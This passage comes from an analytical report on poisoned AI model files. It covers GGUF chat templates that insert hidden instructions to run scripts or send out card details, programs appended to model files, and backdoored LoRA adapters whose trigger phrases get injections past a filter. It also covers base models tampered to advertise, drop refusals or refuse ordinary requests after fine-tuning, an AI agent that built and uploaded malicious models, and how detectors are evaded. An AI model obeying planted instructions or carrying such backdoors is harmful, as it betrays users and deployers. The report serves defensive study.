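Several of the look-alike repositories described above contained no working model, so a user would soon have noticed a problem. A more careful attacker can publish a working model and put the harmful part elsewhere in the file. On 27 November 2026, Düzgün reported five such models on the blog of Malspark, a security project. All five used GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into a single file. According to Fogel and colleagues, about 90% of the quantized models on Hugging Face use it. If the bank downloads a ready-made 4-bit copy of its base model, it will probably get a GGUF file, quite possibly one made by a stranger.

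### Where a GGUF file has room for additions

A GGUF file has a fixed order, and the attackers used two places in it.

| Part of the file, in order | What it holds | What the attackers put there |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The format version and the number of entries in the next two parts | Nothing |
| Metadata | Settings, the tokenizer and the chat template | Hidden instructions, in the chat template |
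| Tensor table | The name, shape and position of each tensor (a grid of weights) | Nothing |
| Weights | The numbers themselves | Nothing |
| After the last tensor | Normally nothing | A Windows program |

The chat window never shows instructions that the chat template adds. An attacker can also attach a whole program to the end of the file, after the last tensor. Software that runs GGUF models, such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, reads only the parts of the file that the header and tensor table point to, so the model will load and answer exactly as before.

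Finding such an attachment takes only a subtraction. If the weights begin at position $s$, and tensor $i$ starts $o_i$ bytes after that and is $b_i$ bytes long, then

$$\text{extra bytes} = \text{file size} - \left(s + \max_i\,(o_i + b_i)\right)$$

Extra bytes in a model file, beyond a little padding, need an explanation. Düzgün published a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks for extra bytes and suspicious templates without running the model. It can also write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. The tool is very new, and KIberblick, which had not tested it, advised reading its code before using it.

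### A program first and its trigger later

An account called Mir2k published two of the five models. It created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The other two held working models with an attached program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for.

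Mir2k uploaded these files on 22 and 24 November with clean chat templates. On 26 November it replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates instructed the model to begin every reply with a line for the user to copy and run. Running that line unpacked the hidden program, which loading the model alone did not do.

A scan at upload could have found the attached program but not the instruction, which was added later. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, checks every file again at each commit. But ClamAV looks for malicious software, and the new template was only text asking the model to write something. ClamAV may not have read the attached program either. KIberblick cites Hugging Face documentation that limits the scan to files under 2 gigabytes, and one of the Mir2k models had 9 billion weights,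 which would fill about 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

A company that had pinned the version from 24 November would have kept the clean template, but also the hidden program.

The other three models, identical copies from an account called timdedid, were aimed at AI agents. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it. A bank's customers would trigger this often, with questions such as "What is my card limit?" The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

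### How common such files are

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Five were malicious, and by the next day they had 2,428 downloads, 1,488 of them for a single Mir2k model. The number of people affected is unknown, since one person can download a file several times and many people never run what they download.

Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but most of those repositories contain no GGUF file. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 do, which raises the rate to about one in 45,000. The risk also depends on the kind of model. All five were labelled uncensored, meaning that someone had removed the model's refusals. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels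 in July 2026, and five among those is closer to one in 1,300. A bank would have little reason to choose an uncensored model, but an engineer experimenting on a work laptop might.

These rates describe one day, and a low count on one day doesn't mean that few people publish such files. If malicious repositories typically last a week before removal, five online at any moment would mean about 260 new ones a year. This is only an illustration, because five repositories from two accounts are far too few for a real estimate. The 13 repositories from the JFrog case disappeared two days before the scan. A scan of templates alone on 25 November would have found only three of the five models, because Mir2k had not yet changed its own templates.

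The count also depends on how "malicious" is defined. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF templates, found 24 malicious ones in about 185,000 models, or one in 7,700. It searched for templates that suppress content as well as ones that insert instructions, which may explain some of the difference. The broadest figures come from Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face. The company had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues across 51,700 models, out of more than four million examined, according to The Next Web (2026). That is over 1% of models, but many of the issues may be harmless. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

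A scan like Düzgün's can't find a backdoor in the weights, such as one planted by poisoned training data. It can also miss a disguised template. Fogel and colleagues list several disguises, such as encoding the trigger phrase so that it appears only when the template runs. The scan also covers only model repositories, so it would not have counted the 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces promoting fake game cheats that The Hacker News describes in *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026).

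### What Hugging Face and Ollama did

According to Faisal, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy by 28 November, when downloads had reached 2,807. A copy of one of the timdedid models stayed up on Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads on 29 November. Ollama does not appear to have announced any response.

Hugging Face had known about this kind of attack for over a year. Fogel and colleagues reported it to the company in June 2025. Hugging Face replied within a week that the issue was how the site displays chat templates, not a vulnerability in its system, and that it might consider the issue in later versions. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

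Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, which described poisoned templates in July 2025, warned that an attacker could make a repository's page show a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. A reviewer therefore has to read the template in the downloaded file.

### Template attacks under controlled conditions

The Malspark report shows that attackers use poisoned templates, but not how often models obey them. Fogel and colleagues measured this on 18 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They added fewer than ten lines to each model's template. If $T(m)$ is the text that the original template produces from a conversation $m$, the altered template produces

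$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi + T(m) & \text{if the user's latest message contains } \tau \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the trigger phrase, $\pi$ is the attacker's instruction, and the plus sign joins the two texts. The instruction comes first, even before the deployer's standing instructions, in the position that models learn to treat as most authoritative.

The researchers tested each model with the original and the altered template, and with and without the trigger. In one experiment, the phrase "please answer precisely" caused the altered template to insert an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. In others, a request for references caused it to insert an instruction to include the attacker's web link. The table gives averages across the models.

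| Measure | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 90% | 15% |
| Replies with a visible attacker's link | 0% | 90% |
| Replies with the link in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Replies with the link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. With both together, Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2% of the factual questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B answered 68% correctly. Within the Llama family, larger models followed the false instruction more consistently, so a more capable base model may make the bank more vulnerable.

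The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines, the programs that run a model: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. This is expected, because each engine runs the template before the model receives any input.

They also tested the attack on agents using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that includes online banking. The altered template made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task in 61% of cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%. Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's task in only 19% of cases, mostly because it focused on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, not because it recognised an attack.

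Defences against malicious text in emails and web pages did little to stop the attack, because the false instruction doesn't come from either. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

A trigger can be text that the model routinely encounters, rather than a phrase that someone has to type. In a demonstration with a shopping agent, the altered template activated when the words "Card Number" and "CVV" appeared, as they do on any checkout page. The bank's assistant would also encounter these words constantly. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the shopping agent sent the (fake) card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that didn't reach the checkout, it sent nothing to the server.

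### Why testing the weights doesn't help

The bank's engineers might test the base model in their training software with the publisher's template, then deploy a GGUF copy that contains a different one. Customers would then receive responses produced with a template that the test did not use, so a perfect score is equally likely whether the deployed template is clean or poisoned. The same is true of a benchmark result published by someone else, and even of proof that the weights in the two files are identical.

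Testing the actual GGUF file is better. It would have exposed the Mir2k models at the first reply, because their instruction applied to every conversation. But a template with a trigger would still pass, because without the trigger the model receives the same text as under a clean template.

A template is readable, unlike a backdoor in the weights. The bank can extract it from the file and compare it line by line with the publisher's. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale, because many organisations change their templates for good reasons and each change would raise an alarm. This is much less of a problem for the bank than for a registry, because the bank can keep one approved template and reject any other. An exact comparison would detect the change even if the trigger were disguised. The bank can also configure the inference engine to use its approved template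 instead of the one in the file, as ThreatRoundup recommends.

A registry could probably have someone read every distinct template, which is more than Fogel and colleagues suggest. In April 2026, they counted about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates. One person spending ten minutes on each could read them all in about 13 working weeks, and would then need to read only new ones.

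### Pickle and safetensors files

Other formats have different weaknesses.

| Format | Can loading the file run code? | Can a program hide after the weights? | Where is the chat template? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF | Not by design | Yes | Usually in the same file |
| Pickle | Yes | An attacker has no need to hide it there | In a separate file |
| Safetensors | No | No | In a separate file |

Pickle is Python's general format for saving data, and PyTorch has long used it for weights. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the saved data, and a step can call almost any function on the computer. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository whose two pickle files had the usual names for LoRA weights. Loading either one ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had marked the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still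 download it, so the warning may not protect a server that fetches its adapters automatically.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes one safeguard, a public list of the functions that each pickle file imports. Picklescan, a tool that Hugging Face uses, checks these against a list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that researchers at another company, Checkmarx, found functions that could run code but weren't on Picklescan's list. ReversingLabs also found malicious files that the tool couldn't scan properly because they were broken. Python follows a pickle's steps in order, so a harmful step near the start can run before the fault stops the loading. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default refused to run arbitrary functions from these files, which is a stronger protection than a list of dangerous functions.

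Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed as a replacement, stores only the weights and a description of them. Its loader rejects a file if the tensors don't fill it exactly, so the Mir2k method of attaching a program would fail. But the chat template is in a separate file that an attacker can alter just as easily, so safetensors prevents only half of the Mir2k attack. The bank can avoid trusting a stranger's GGUF copy by making its own from the publisher's safetensors files, but it should still read the template.

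### Custom code in a model repository

A model repository can contain executable code even if its weight files are safe. Hugging Face's software includes code for common model designs, but a new design may need its own. The publisher can add Python files to the repository and refer to them in the model's configuration file. The software runs these files if the user has set the `trust_remote_code` option.

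JFrog's fake tuned model used this route. According to ThreatRoundup, anyone who loaded `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` with the option on would have run the attacker's code before the software looked for any weights. The code uploaded the stolen credentials to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, where the traffic could look like ordinary use of the site. Companies can let their servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

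The first upload also contained the same code in two pickle files, and a template that tried to break out of the template engine. Current versions of PyTorch and Hugging Face's main library block both, but they can't block code that the user has agreed to run. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with only the custom code. It had no weight files to scan, and Hugging Face displayed no warning.

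JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded these models. Fourteen seconds after uploading the first one, the agent tested it on its own machine and in doing so published its own keys and task list.

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should prevent this kind of attack, but the check that enforces the setting has sometimes failed. Mascellino describes one such flaw in Hugging Face's image-generation library, which checked the configuration file in one request and loaded the model in another about 0.3 seconds later. An attacker who changed the file between the two requests could get code past the check. The attacker could briefly publish a malicious version of a popular model, then restore the original, and rely on the change falling between some users' two requests. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in May 2026 by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Requesting a fixed commit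 should also have prevented the attack, since both requests would then have returned the same version.

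## Backdoored adapters on a genuine base model

The bank can replace a suspicious chat template and refuse to run a stranger's code, but it can't do without an adapter's weights, because they are the reason it downloaded the adapter. Suppose it wants a filter that stops malicious messages before they reach its support assistant, and an engineer finds a ready-made adapter on Hugging Face. The bank can check the base model against the publisher's digest, but the adapter's digest only confirms that the bank received the file the adapter's author uploaded. Li and colleagues list a separate kind of access in which the attacker releases a backdoored adapter for others to download and merge.

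Travis Lelle built and poisoned exactly this kind of filter in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*.

### From 10 poisoned examples to 25

Lelle trained rank-16 adapters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open model, to label each message as benign or as an injection, meaning text that tries to override a model's instructions. The clean training set had 546 labelled messages. To poison it, Lelle copied some of the injections, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy and labelled the copies benign. (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) An attacker who knew the phrase could then get injections past the filter.

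Attack success here is the share of 60 test injections that the adapter labels benign when the phrase comes first. It rose over a narrow range, and earlier in a 7B model from the same family:

| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1.5B model | Attack success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these figures are averages of three runs, and others come from one run. The small model passed 50% at 19 examples, close to the 17 to 20 that Souly and colleagues' formula gives for a larger Llama model.

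Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. In single runs on the 1.5B model, clean accuracy was 95.7% both with no poison and with 25 poisoned examples. Both versions caught 91.7% of injections that did not contain the trigger.

The paper describes 25 examples as 4.2% of the training set, but 25 of 571 is 4.4%. The lower figure matches 23 of the original 546, and 23 is the number at which average attack success first passed 90%. The paper's summary of the 7B results reports 58% success with five poisoned examples, but that was the best of three runs, and the other two reached 3% and 15%.

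Runs with the same number of poisoned examples often differed this much near the threshold. Lelle attributes the differences to which injections were copied, but each new seed also changed the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

Attack success also depended on the adapter's rank. With 25 poisoned examples, it averaged 53% in the 1.5B model at rank 8 and was 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while clean accuracy hardly changed. A low rank isn't much protection, though, because the adapter's publisher chooses the rank and could probably compensate for a low one with more poisoned examples.

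### Related words that also work as triggers

The attacker doesn't have to repeat the exact phrase. Lelle tried 42 prefixes on the finished adapters. On the 1.5B model with 25 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs worked 92% of the time, compared with only 20% for citations of other standards in the same form, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1". The model had apparently learned to associate "RFC" and a number, rather than technical citations in general, with the benign label.

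Llama 3.2 1B learned a different trigger from the same data. In the two adapters with a strong backdoor, almost any prefix beginning with lowercase "per" worked, because Llama's tokenizer splits off "per" as a separate token. For example, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked 85% to 90% of the time. New RFC citations with section numbers worked only about a quarter of the time.

A longer trigger made mostly of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", gave a third result. On the 1.5B Qwen model it worked 79% of the time on average, and so did some close rewordings, but no other kind of prefix worked more than 3% of the time. Lelle can't yet explain which part of a trigger a model will respond to. A tester therefore can't predict which words to try, even with a good guess about the attacker's style.

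### Testing an adapter with many prefixes

Lelle's first detector takes advantage of this spread to related words. The tester puts each of about 20 prefixes in front of the test injections and records the share $r_p$ that the adapter labels benign. For $m$ prefixes, two numbers summarise the results:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p \qquad\qquad \text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \text{mean}$$

A backdoor that responds to only one phrase raises the gap, and one that responds to many phrases also raises the mean. A clean adapter had a gap of 0.02 and a mean close to zero. With 15 poisoned examples, the gap was 0.21 and the mean was 0.07. With 25, the gap was 0.70 and the mean was 0.30.

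Lelle then compared 4 clean adapters with 30 poisoned ones, made with 15 to 24 poisoned examples, and set the alarm threshold at the highest clean score. The AUC is the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 1.000 when the list contained any RFC citation, even without the exact trigger. With no RFC citations, it fell to 0.908 for the gap and 0.925 for the mean, and the alarm missed four or five of the 30 poisoned adapters.

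The result was worse for the longer trigger when the list contained nothing similar. The clean adapter had a gap of 0.029, while the three poisoned ones had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031.

Lelle reports that the alarm threshold worked on the 7B model and on Llama without adjustment, but tested only one clean adapter on each. In the experiment with the longer trigger, a clean adapter scored 0.031 on a larger list of prefixes, which is above the threshold of 0.025 and would have caused a false alarm. With 60 test injections, one changed answer moves a prefix's rate by 0.017, so the alarm can depend on one or two answers.

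The method also works better on a filter than on a chat assistant. A filter gives only two answers, so the tester knows which wrong answer to look for. With the bank's support assistant, the tester would have to guess both the trigger and the planted behaviour.

A tester can also search for a trigger instead of relying on a fixed list, by changing a prefix step by step and keeping the changes that push the answer towards "benign". A simple version of this search perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. An older method, STRIP, mixes unrelated text into a message and treats unusually steady answers as a sign of a trigger. It mistook the clean adapters for poisoned ones and the poisoned for clean, because the clean adapters gave steadier answers in this test.

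### Measuring the weights

Lelle's second detector doesn't run the model at all. The adapter corrects 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. For each correction $BA$, the detector computes

$$s = \frac{\lVert BA \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{in}\,d_{out}}}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so $s$ is the typical size of one entry. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of the 196 values, which measures how unevenly training spread its changes across the model.

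This calculation separated all the clean adapters from the poisoned ones in the same set of 34. Clean scores ranged from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, and poisoned scores from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴. The calculation takes less than a second, and it detected every poisoned adapter that the prefix test had missed.

On the 7B model, the same score was little better than guessing. Lelle compared 4 clean adapters with 19 poisoned ones and got an AUC of 0.65. The clean scores ranged from 5.78 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.32 × 10⁻⁵, and the poisoned ones from 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. Eleven of the 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. Lelle also tried 18 other statistics on the weights, and none had an AUC above 0.70.

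The score failed because it depended more on the seed than on the poison. Adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00, and those with seed 42 between 6.23 and 6.42, whether or not their data contained poison. At 1.5B, poisoning raised the average score by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters. At 7B, it raised the score by only a quarter of that variation, and adding more clean adapters for comparison wouldn't fix this.

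Even at 1.5B, the perfect result was narrow. The four clean adapters differed only in their seed, so they are weak evidence about clean adapters trained on other data or for longer. The threshold for rank 16 flagged all three clean adapters at rank 32 and missed all three poisoned ones at rank 8. On Llama 3.2 1B, this score failed, but the average size of the corrections separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, a meaningless statistic would separate them perfectly in either direction one time in ten, and Lelle reported results for ten statistics.

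Lelle did not try to evade either detector when training the poisoned adapters. A real attacker could train the same backdoor with several seeds and publish the version with the lowest score.

### Training a classifier on many adapters

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, combined several statistics instead of relying on one. Their detector looks at the corrections to four matrices in a single layer. It splits each correction into independent directions with different strengths, as GradSentry does with gradients. It then records five numbers for each matrix:

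- the strength of the strongest direction
- that direction's share of the total
- how evenly the strength is spread
- the overall size of the correction
- whether a few entries are unusually large

A simple statistical model, logistic regression, turns the resulting 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter is poisoned.

They built a separate detector for each of three models with roughly 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. Each detector correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was tested on, 50 clean and 50 poisoned.

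The attacker in this study didn't know about the detector. The test also used the same two triggers as the training set, the letters "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", so it doesn't show how well the detector would work on an unfamiliar backdoor. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. The bank could tolerate that rate for a handful of adapters, but a registry that screened 100,000 could face about 6,000 false alarms.

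The two studies disagree about which traces a backdoor leaves in the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the size of the correction was a weak clue on its own, while the strongest direction's share was a fairly good one. Lelle found that size worked best and that the dominance of one direction was nearly useless. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' example, the backdoor prints the word "HACKED", and a fixed output like this may need a more concentrated change than switching between two labels, though neither study tested this explanation.

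### An attack that PEFTGuard missed

PEFTGuard, a detector published in 2025, also learns to classify adapters from examples, but it uses their weights more directly instead of reducing them to a few summary statistics. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested PEFTGuard in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* against CBA, an attack that turns a public adapter into a backdoored copy.

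The attacker usually has the adapter but not its training data. Chen and colleagues surveyed 311 adapters and found that about 89% had no fully public dataset. CBA therefore begins by having a language model write inputs for the adapter's task and having the original adapter answer them. The attacker keeps the inputs that activate parts of the adapter that earlier inputs didn't. This produced between 330 and 1,520 examples for each of four public adapters.

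The attacker then poisons up to 30% of these examples and trains a second adapter, with the original already merged into the base. The second adapter has a strong backdoor, but the planted behaviour also appears too often without the trigger. To reduce this, the attacker blends the two adapters. Each LoRA correction passes through $r$ intermediate numbers between $A$ and $B$. The attacker scales the weights behind each one, measures how much the model's normal output changes, and ranks them from most to least important. The blended weights for intermediate number $i$ are

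$$W_i = c_i\,W_i^{\text{clean}} + (1 - c_i)\,W_i^{\text{poisoned}}, \qquad c_i = a - b \cdot \text{rank}_i$$

The most important ones keep more of their original weights, and the least important ones take more from the poisoned adapter. Without further training, the attacker can make the backdoor stronger or harder to detect by changing $a$ and $b$.

The table gives the results for the four adapters. LLMScan is another detector, which examines the model's internal computation while it runs.

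| Adapter's task | Attack success | Planted behaviour without the full trigger | Poisoned versions PEFTGuard caught | Poisoned versions LLMScan caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether replies are safe | 82% | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| General chat | 78% | 35% | 0% | 22% |
| Hiding personal details | 77% | 18% | 0% | 89% |
| Medical questions | 67% | 34% | 0% | 25% |

PEFTGuard classified every adapter as clean, whether or not it was backdoored. CBA's careful blending may not be why it missed the backdoors. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they trained PEFTGuard or report its results on cruder backdoors in the same adapters, so it might have missed those too. They also don't describe any attempt to design the attack to evade PEFTGuard. An attacker who had studied the detector could presumably evade it at least as well.

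Using these adapters might have revealed more than PEFTGuard did. The attackers meant the chat adapter to write negatively about Joe Biden, but it did the same in 35% of tests on other subjects. The medical adapter was meant to recommend one brand of medicine to basketball players, but it recommended that brand in 34% of other cases. The bank should therefore test an adapter on a wide range of ordinary requests even if a weight scan finds nothing.

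### Checking each prompt

Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, leave the adapter in use and try to reject prompts that contain a trigger. At each matrix the adapter corrects, $A$ turns the model's internal numbers for each token into a short list of $r$ numbers. If $M$ is the largest magnitude of this list for any token in the prompt, and $\bar{a}$ is the average magnitude over all the tokens, the score at that matrix is

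$$s = M \log\left(1 + \frac{M}{\bar{a}}\right)$$

The score is high when a few tokens produce a much stronger response than the rest, as triggers tended to do in the tests. Before deployment, LoRAScan computes the score for 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of matrices where it varies least. It then rejects any prompt whose average score at these matrices is far above normal. LoRAScan rejected 98% of triggered prompts with this selection, 81% when it used all the matrices and 55% when it used a random 5%.

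The test set was 75 backdoored adapters from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark, covering five models, five types of attack and three planted behaviours. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts with a trigger and accepted 96.59% of 12,475 without one. In the worst combination of model and behaviour, it accepted about 5% of prompts with a trigger.

These backdoors weren't designed to evade LoRAScan. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train an adapter to smooth out the spikes, but didn't test this.

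At this false-alarm rate, a bank that receives 10,000 legitimate messages a day would reject about 340 of them. If one message in 10,000 contained a trigger, almost every rejection would be a mistake. The bank could send rejected messages to a human agent, and it might get fewer false alarms by calibrating on its own customers' messages. It would also have to keep the adapter separate from the base model, because a merged model no longer stores the $A$ matrices separately.

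Obidov and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoors. With no defence, the planted behaviour appeared on about 97% of triggered prompts. Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced this to 9%, but it also damaged some models. One set of Llama-3 adapters went from answering 3% of harmful requests that contained no trigger to answering 52% of them. Storing the weights at lower precision did little, and the planted behaviour still appeared on at least 82% of triggered prompts in every group.

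### Combining adapters

A company may want to use several adapters together, such as one for banking questions and another for a polite tone. Leaving out the scaling constants, adding two corrections gives

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

If the second adapter has a backdoor, the sum still contains its whole correction. Liu and colleagues' attack LoRATK exploits this. Chen and colleagues write that in this line of attack, the attacker trains one poisoned adapter and merges it into many others instead of poisoning each one separately. They object that it relies on shared datasets and similar tasks, which an attacker may not have.

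In their own tests, adding a poisoned adapter to a clean one gave attack success rates of 21% to 64% on the four public adapters, compared with 72% to 95% for a poisoned adapter trained from scratch. The addition therefore weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. When they averaged a poisoned adapter with the clean safety judge, attack success rose from 16% to 83% as they increased the poisoned adapter's share.

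The result also depends on how the software combines the files. If it adds the $A$ matrices together and the $B$ matrices together, then multiplying the sums gives

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two terms belong to neither adapter, so testing each adapter separately does not measure their effect. The bank should scan the adapters before combining them, while each author's changes are still separate, and then test the combination as a new model.

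### Six years of research on detectors

Most of the detector results above come from tests that the designers set up themselves. In TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020, independent evaluators tested several teams' detectors on models the teams couldn't see. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that inspecting weights is fast and works best on small models when there are reference models to compare with. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to distinguish statistically. Lelle's failure at 7B fits this pattern, although 7B is small by current standards.

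Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful method in the programme's tests, particularly as the models grew, but it needs much more computation. It is also harder to use on language models, because the number of possible texts is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models.

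That judgement may be too pessimistic for adapters. The bank has the genuine base model and knows that any backdoor must be in the adapter, a file of about 100 megabytes, whereas TrojAI's evaluators often had to examine a whole model of unknown origin. LoRAScan's results suggest that this helps, at least until attackers adapt to it.

Examining a model's internal activations isn't a reliable way to find a backdoor either. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers broke a language model's activations into thousands of simpler features and looked for any that appeared with the trigger word "playfully". The poisoned model differed from a clean one in several layers, but it differed in the same way on harmless text, so the researchers couldn't link any feature to the backdoor.

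A detector can also find a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models learn accidental shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can exploit these too. A positive scan is therefore a reason to reject an adapter, but it doesn't prove that the adapter's author was dishonest. Repairing the adapter is rarely worth the risk, because the programme found no way to be certain that a repair had completely removed a backdoor.

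For a task as small as Lelle's filter, the bank could train its own adapter instead of using a stranger's. The clean version needed only 546 public examples and 200 training steps. One person could read all 546 messages in a day and would probably notice an injection preceded by an odd phrase and labeled "benign".

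## Base models that misbehave only after fine-tuning or compression

If the bank trains its own adapter, it no longer has to trust an outside adapter's publisher, but it still has to trust the publisher of the base model. The bank would normally test a base model before building on it, such as by counting how many harmful requests it answers. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built base models that pass such tests but start to misbehave once a customer fine-tunes them on clean data. They call the attack FAB, short for finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors. The attacker only has to publish the model and never sees the customer's dataset. Nobody has to type a trigger, because fine-tuning itself sets off the misbehavior.

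### How the published weights hide the behaviour

The attacker retrains an ordinary model to minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_r)\;+\;\lambda_2\,L_{adv}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta))\;+\;\lambda_3\,L_{adv}(\theta+\varepsilon)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights the attacker will publish and $\theta_r$ for the weights of a benign reference model. The KL term measures how far the two models' next-token predictions differ on ordinary text, so keeping it small makes the published model behave like the benign one. The loss $L_{adv}$ shrinks as a model shows more of the planted behaviour. The attacker applies it to $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$, the weights after a simulated customer has tuned them for 50 steps on Alpaca, and to $\theta+\varepsilon$, the weights with random noise added, but not to the published weights themselves. The noise helps because he can't know in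 which direction a real customer's tuning will push the weights. The three $\lambda$s set how much each term counts.

Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how each published weight affects all 50 steps of the simulated tuning, so the researchers instead take the gradient at the tuned weights and apply it unchanged to the published ones. With this shortcut, preparing a model with 1 billion weights took about three and a half hours on one data-centre GPU.

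The attack depends mainly on simulated tuning. With noise alone, the behaviour never appeared after a customer tuned the model. But adding noise to the simulated tuning raised the success rate on one medical dataset from 10.8% to 43.6%, with almost no extra computation.

### Advertising and lost refusals

In one experiment, the planted behaviour was unwanted advertising for McDonald's. The researchers tuned each tampered model on four public datasets and then asked it 1,500 general questions. One model, tuned on programming examples, suggested celebrating Germany's national day with a meal at McDonald's. In another experiment, the tampered model stopped refusing harmful requests. A judge model rated its replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as a successful attack.

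The table compares the tampered models with ordinary ones tuned on the same data.

| Customer's tuning data | Advertising, tampered Phi-2 | Advertising, ordinary Phi-2 | Harmful replies, tampered Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful replies, ordinary Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| General instructions (AlpacaGPT4) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 55.5% | 11.0% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 0.0% | 89.9% | 42.7% |
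| Mathematics | 65.3% | 0.0% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 22.5% |

Before tuning, the tampered Llama gave slightly fewer harmful replies than the ordinary one, so a bank comparing the two on safety might have picked the tampered model. Tuning on harmless data often makes a model less safe, as it did the ordinary Llama, so a rise in harmful replies does not prove tampering. But a rise to 94.7%, when the ordinary model reaches 24.2%, is much harder to explain without tampering.

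Fine-tuning on general instructions did not trigger the advertising. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that such data directly counteracts it by teaching the model to answer all sorts of questions normally. They also found that the attack was weakest when the customer fine-tuned on the same dataset the attacker had used in his simulation. The bank's support conversations cover one subject, like the medical and mathematics datasets, so they would probably do less than general instructions to suppress advertising in answers about other subjects.

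A third planted behaviour, refusing ordinary requests with a plausible excuse, was harder to activate, probably because most tuning data teaches a model to answer. The rate of such refusals peaked at 25.2%, compared with 3.1% for an untampered model.

### Different tuning settings

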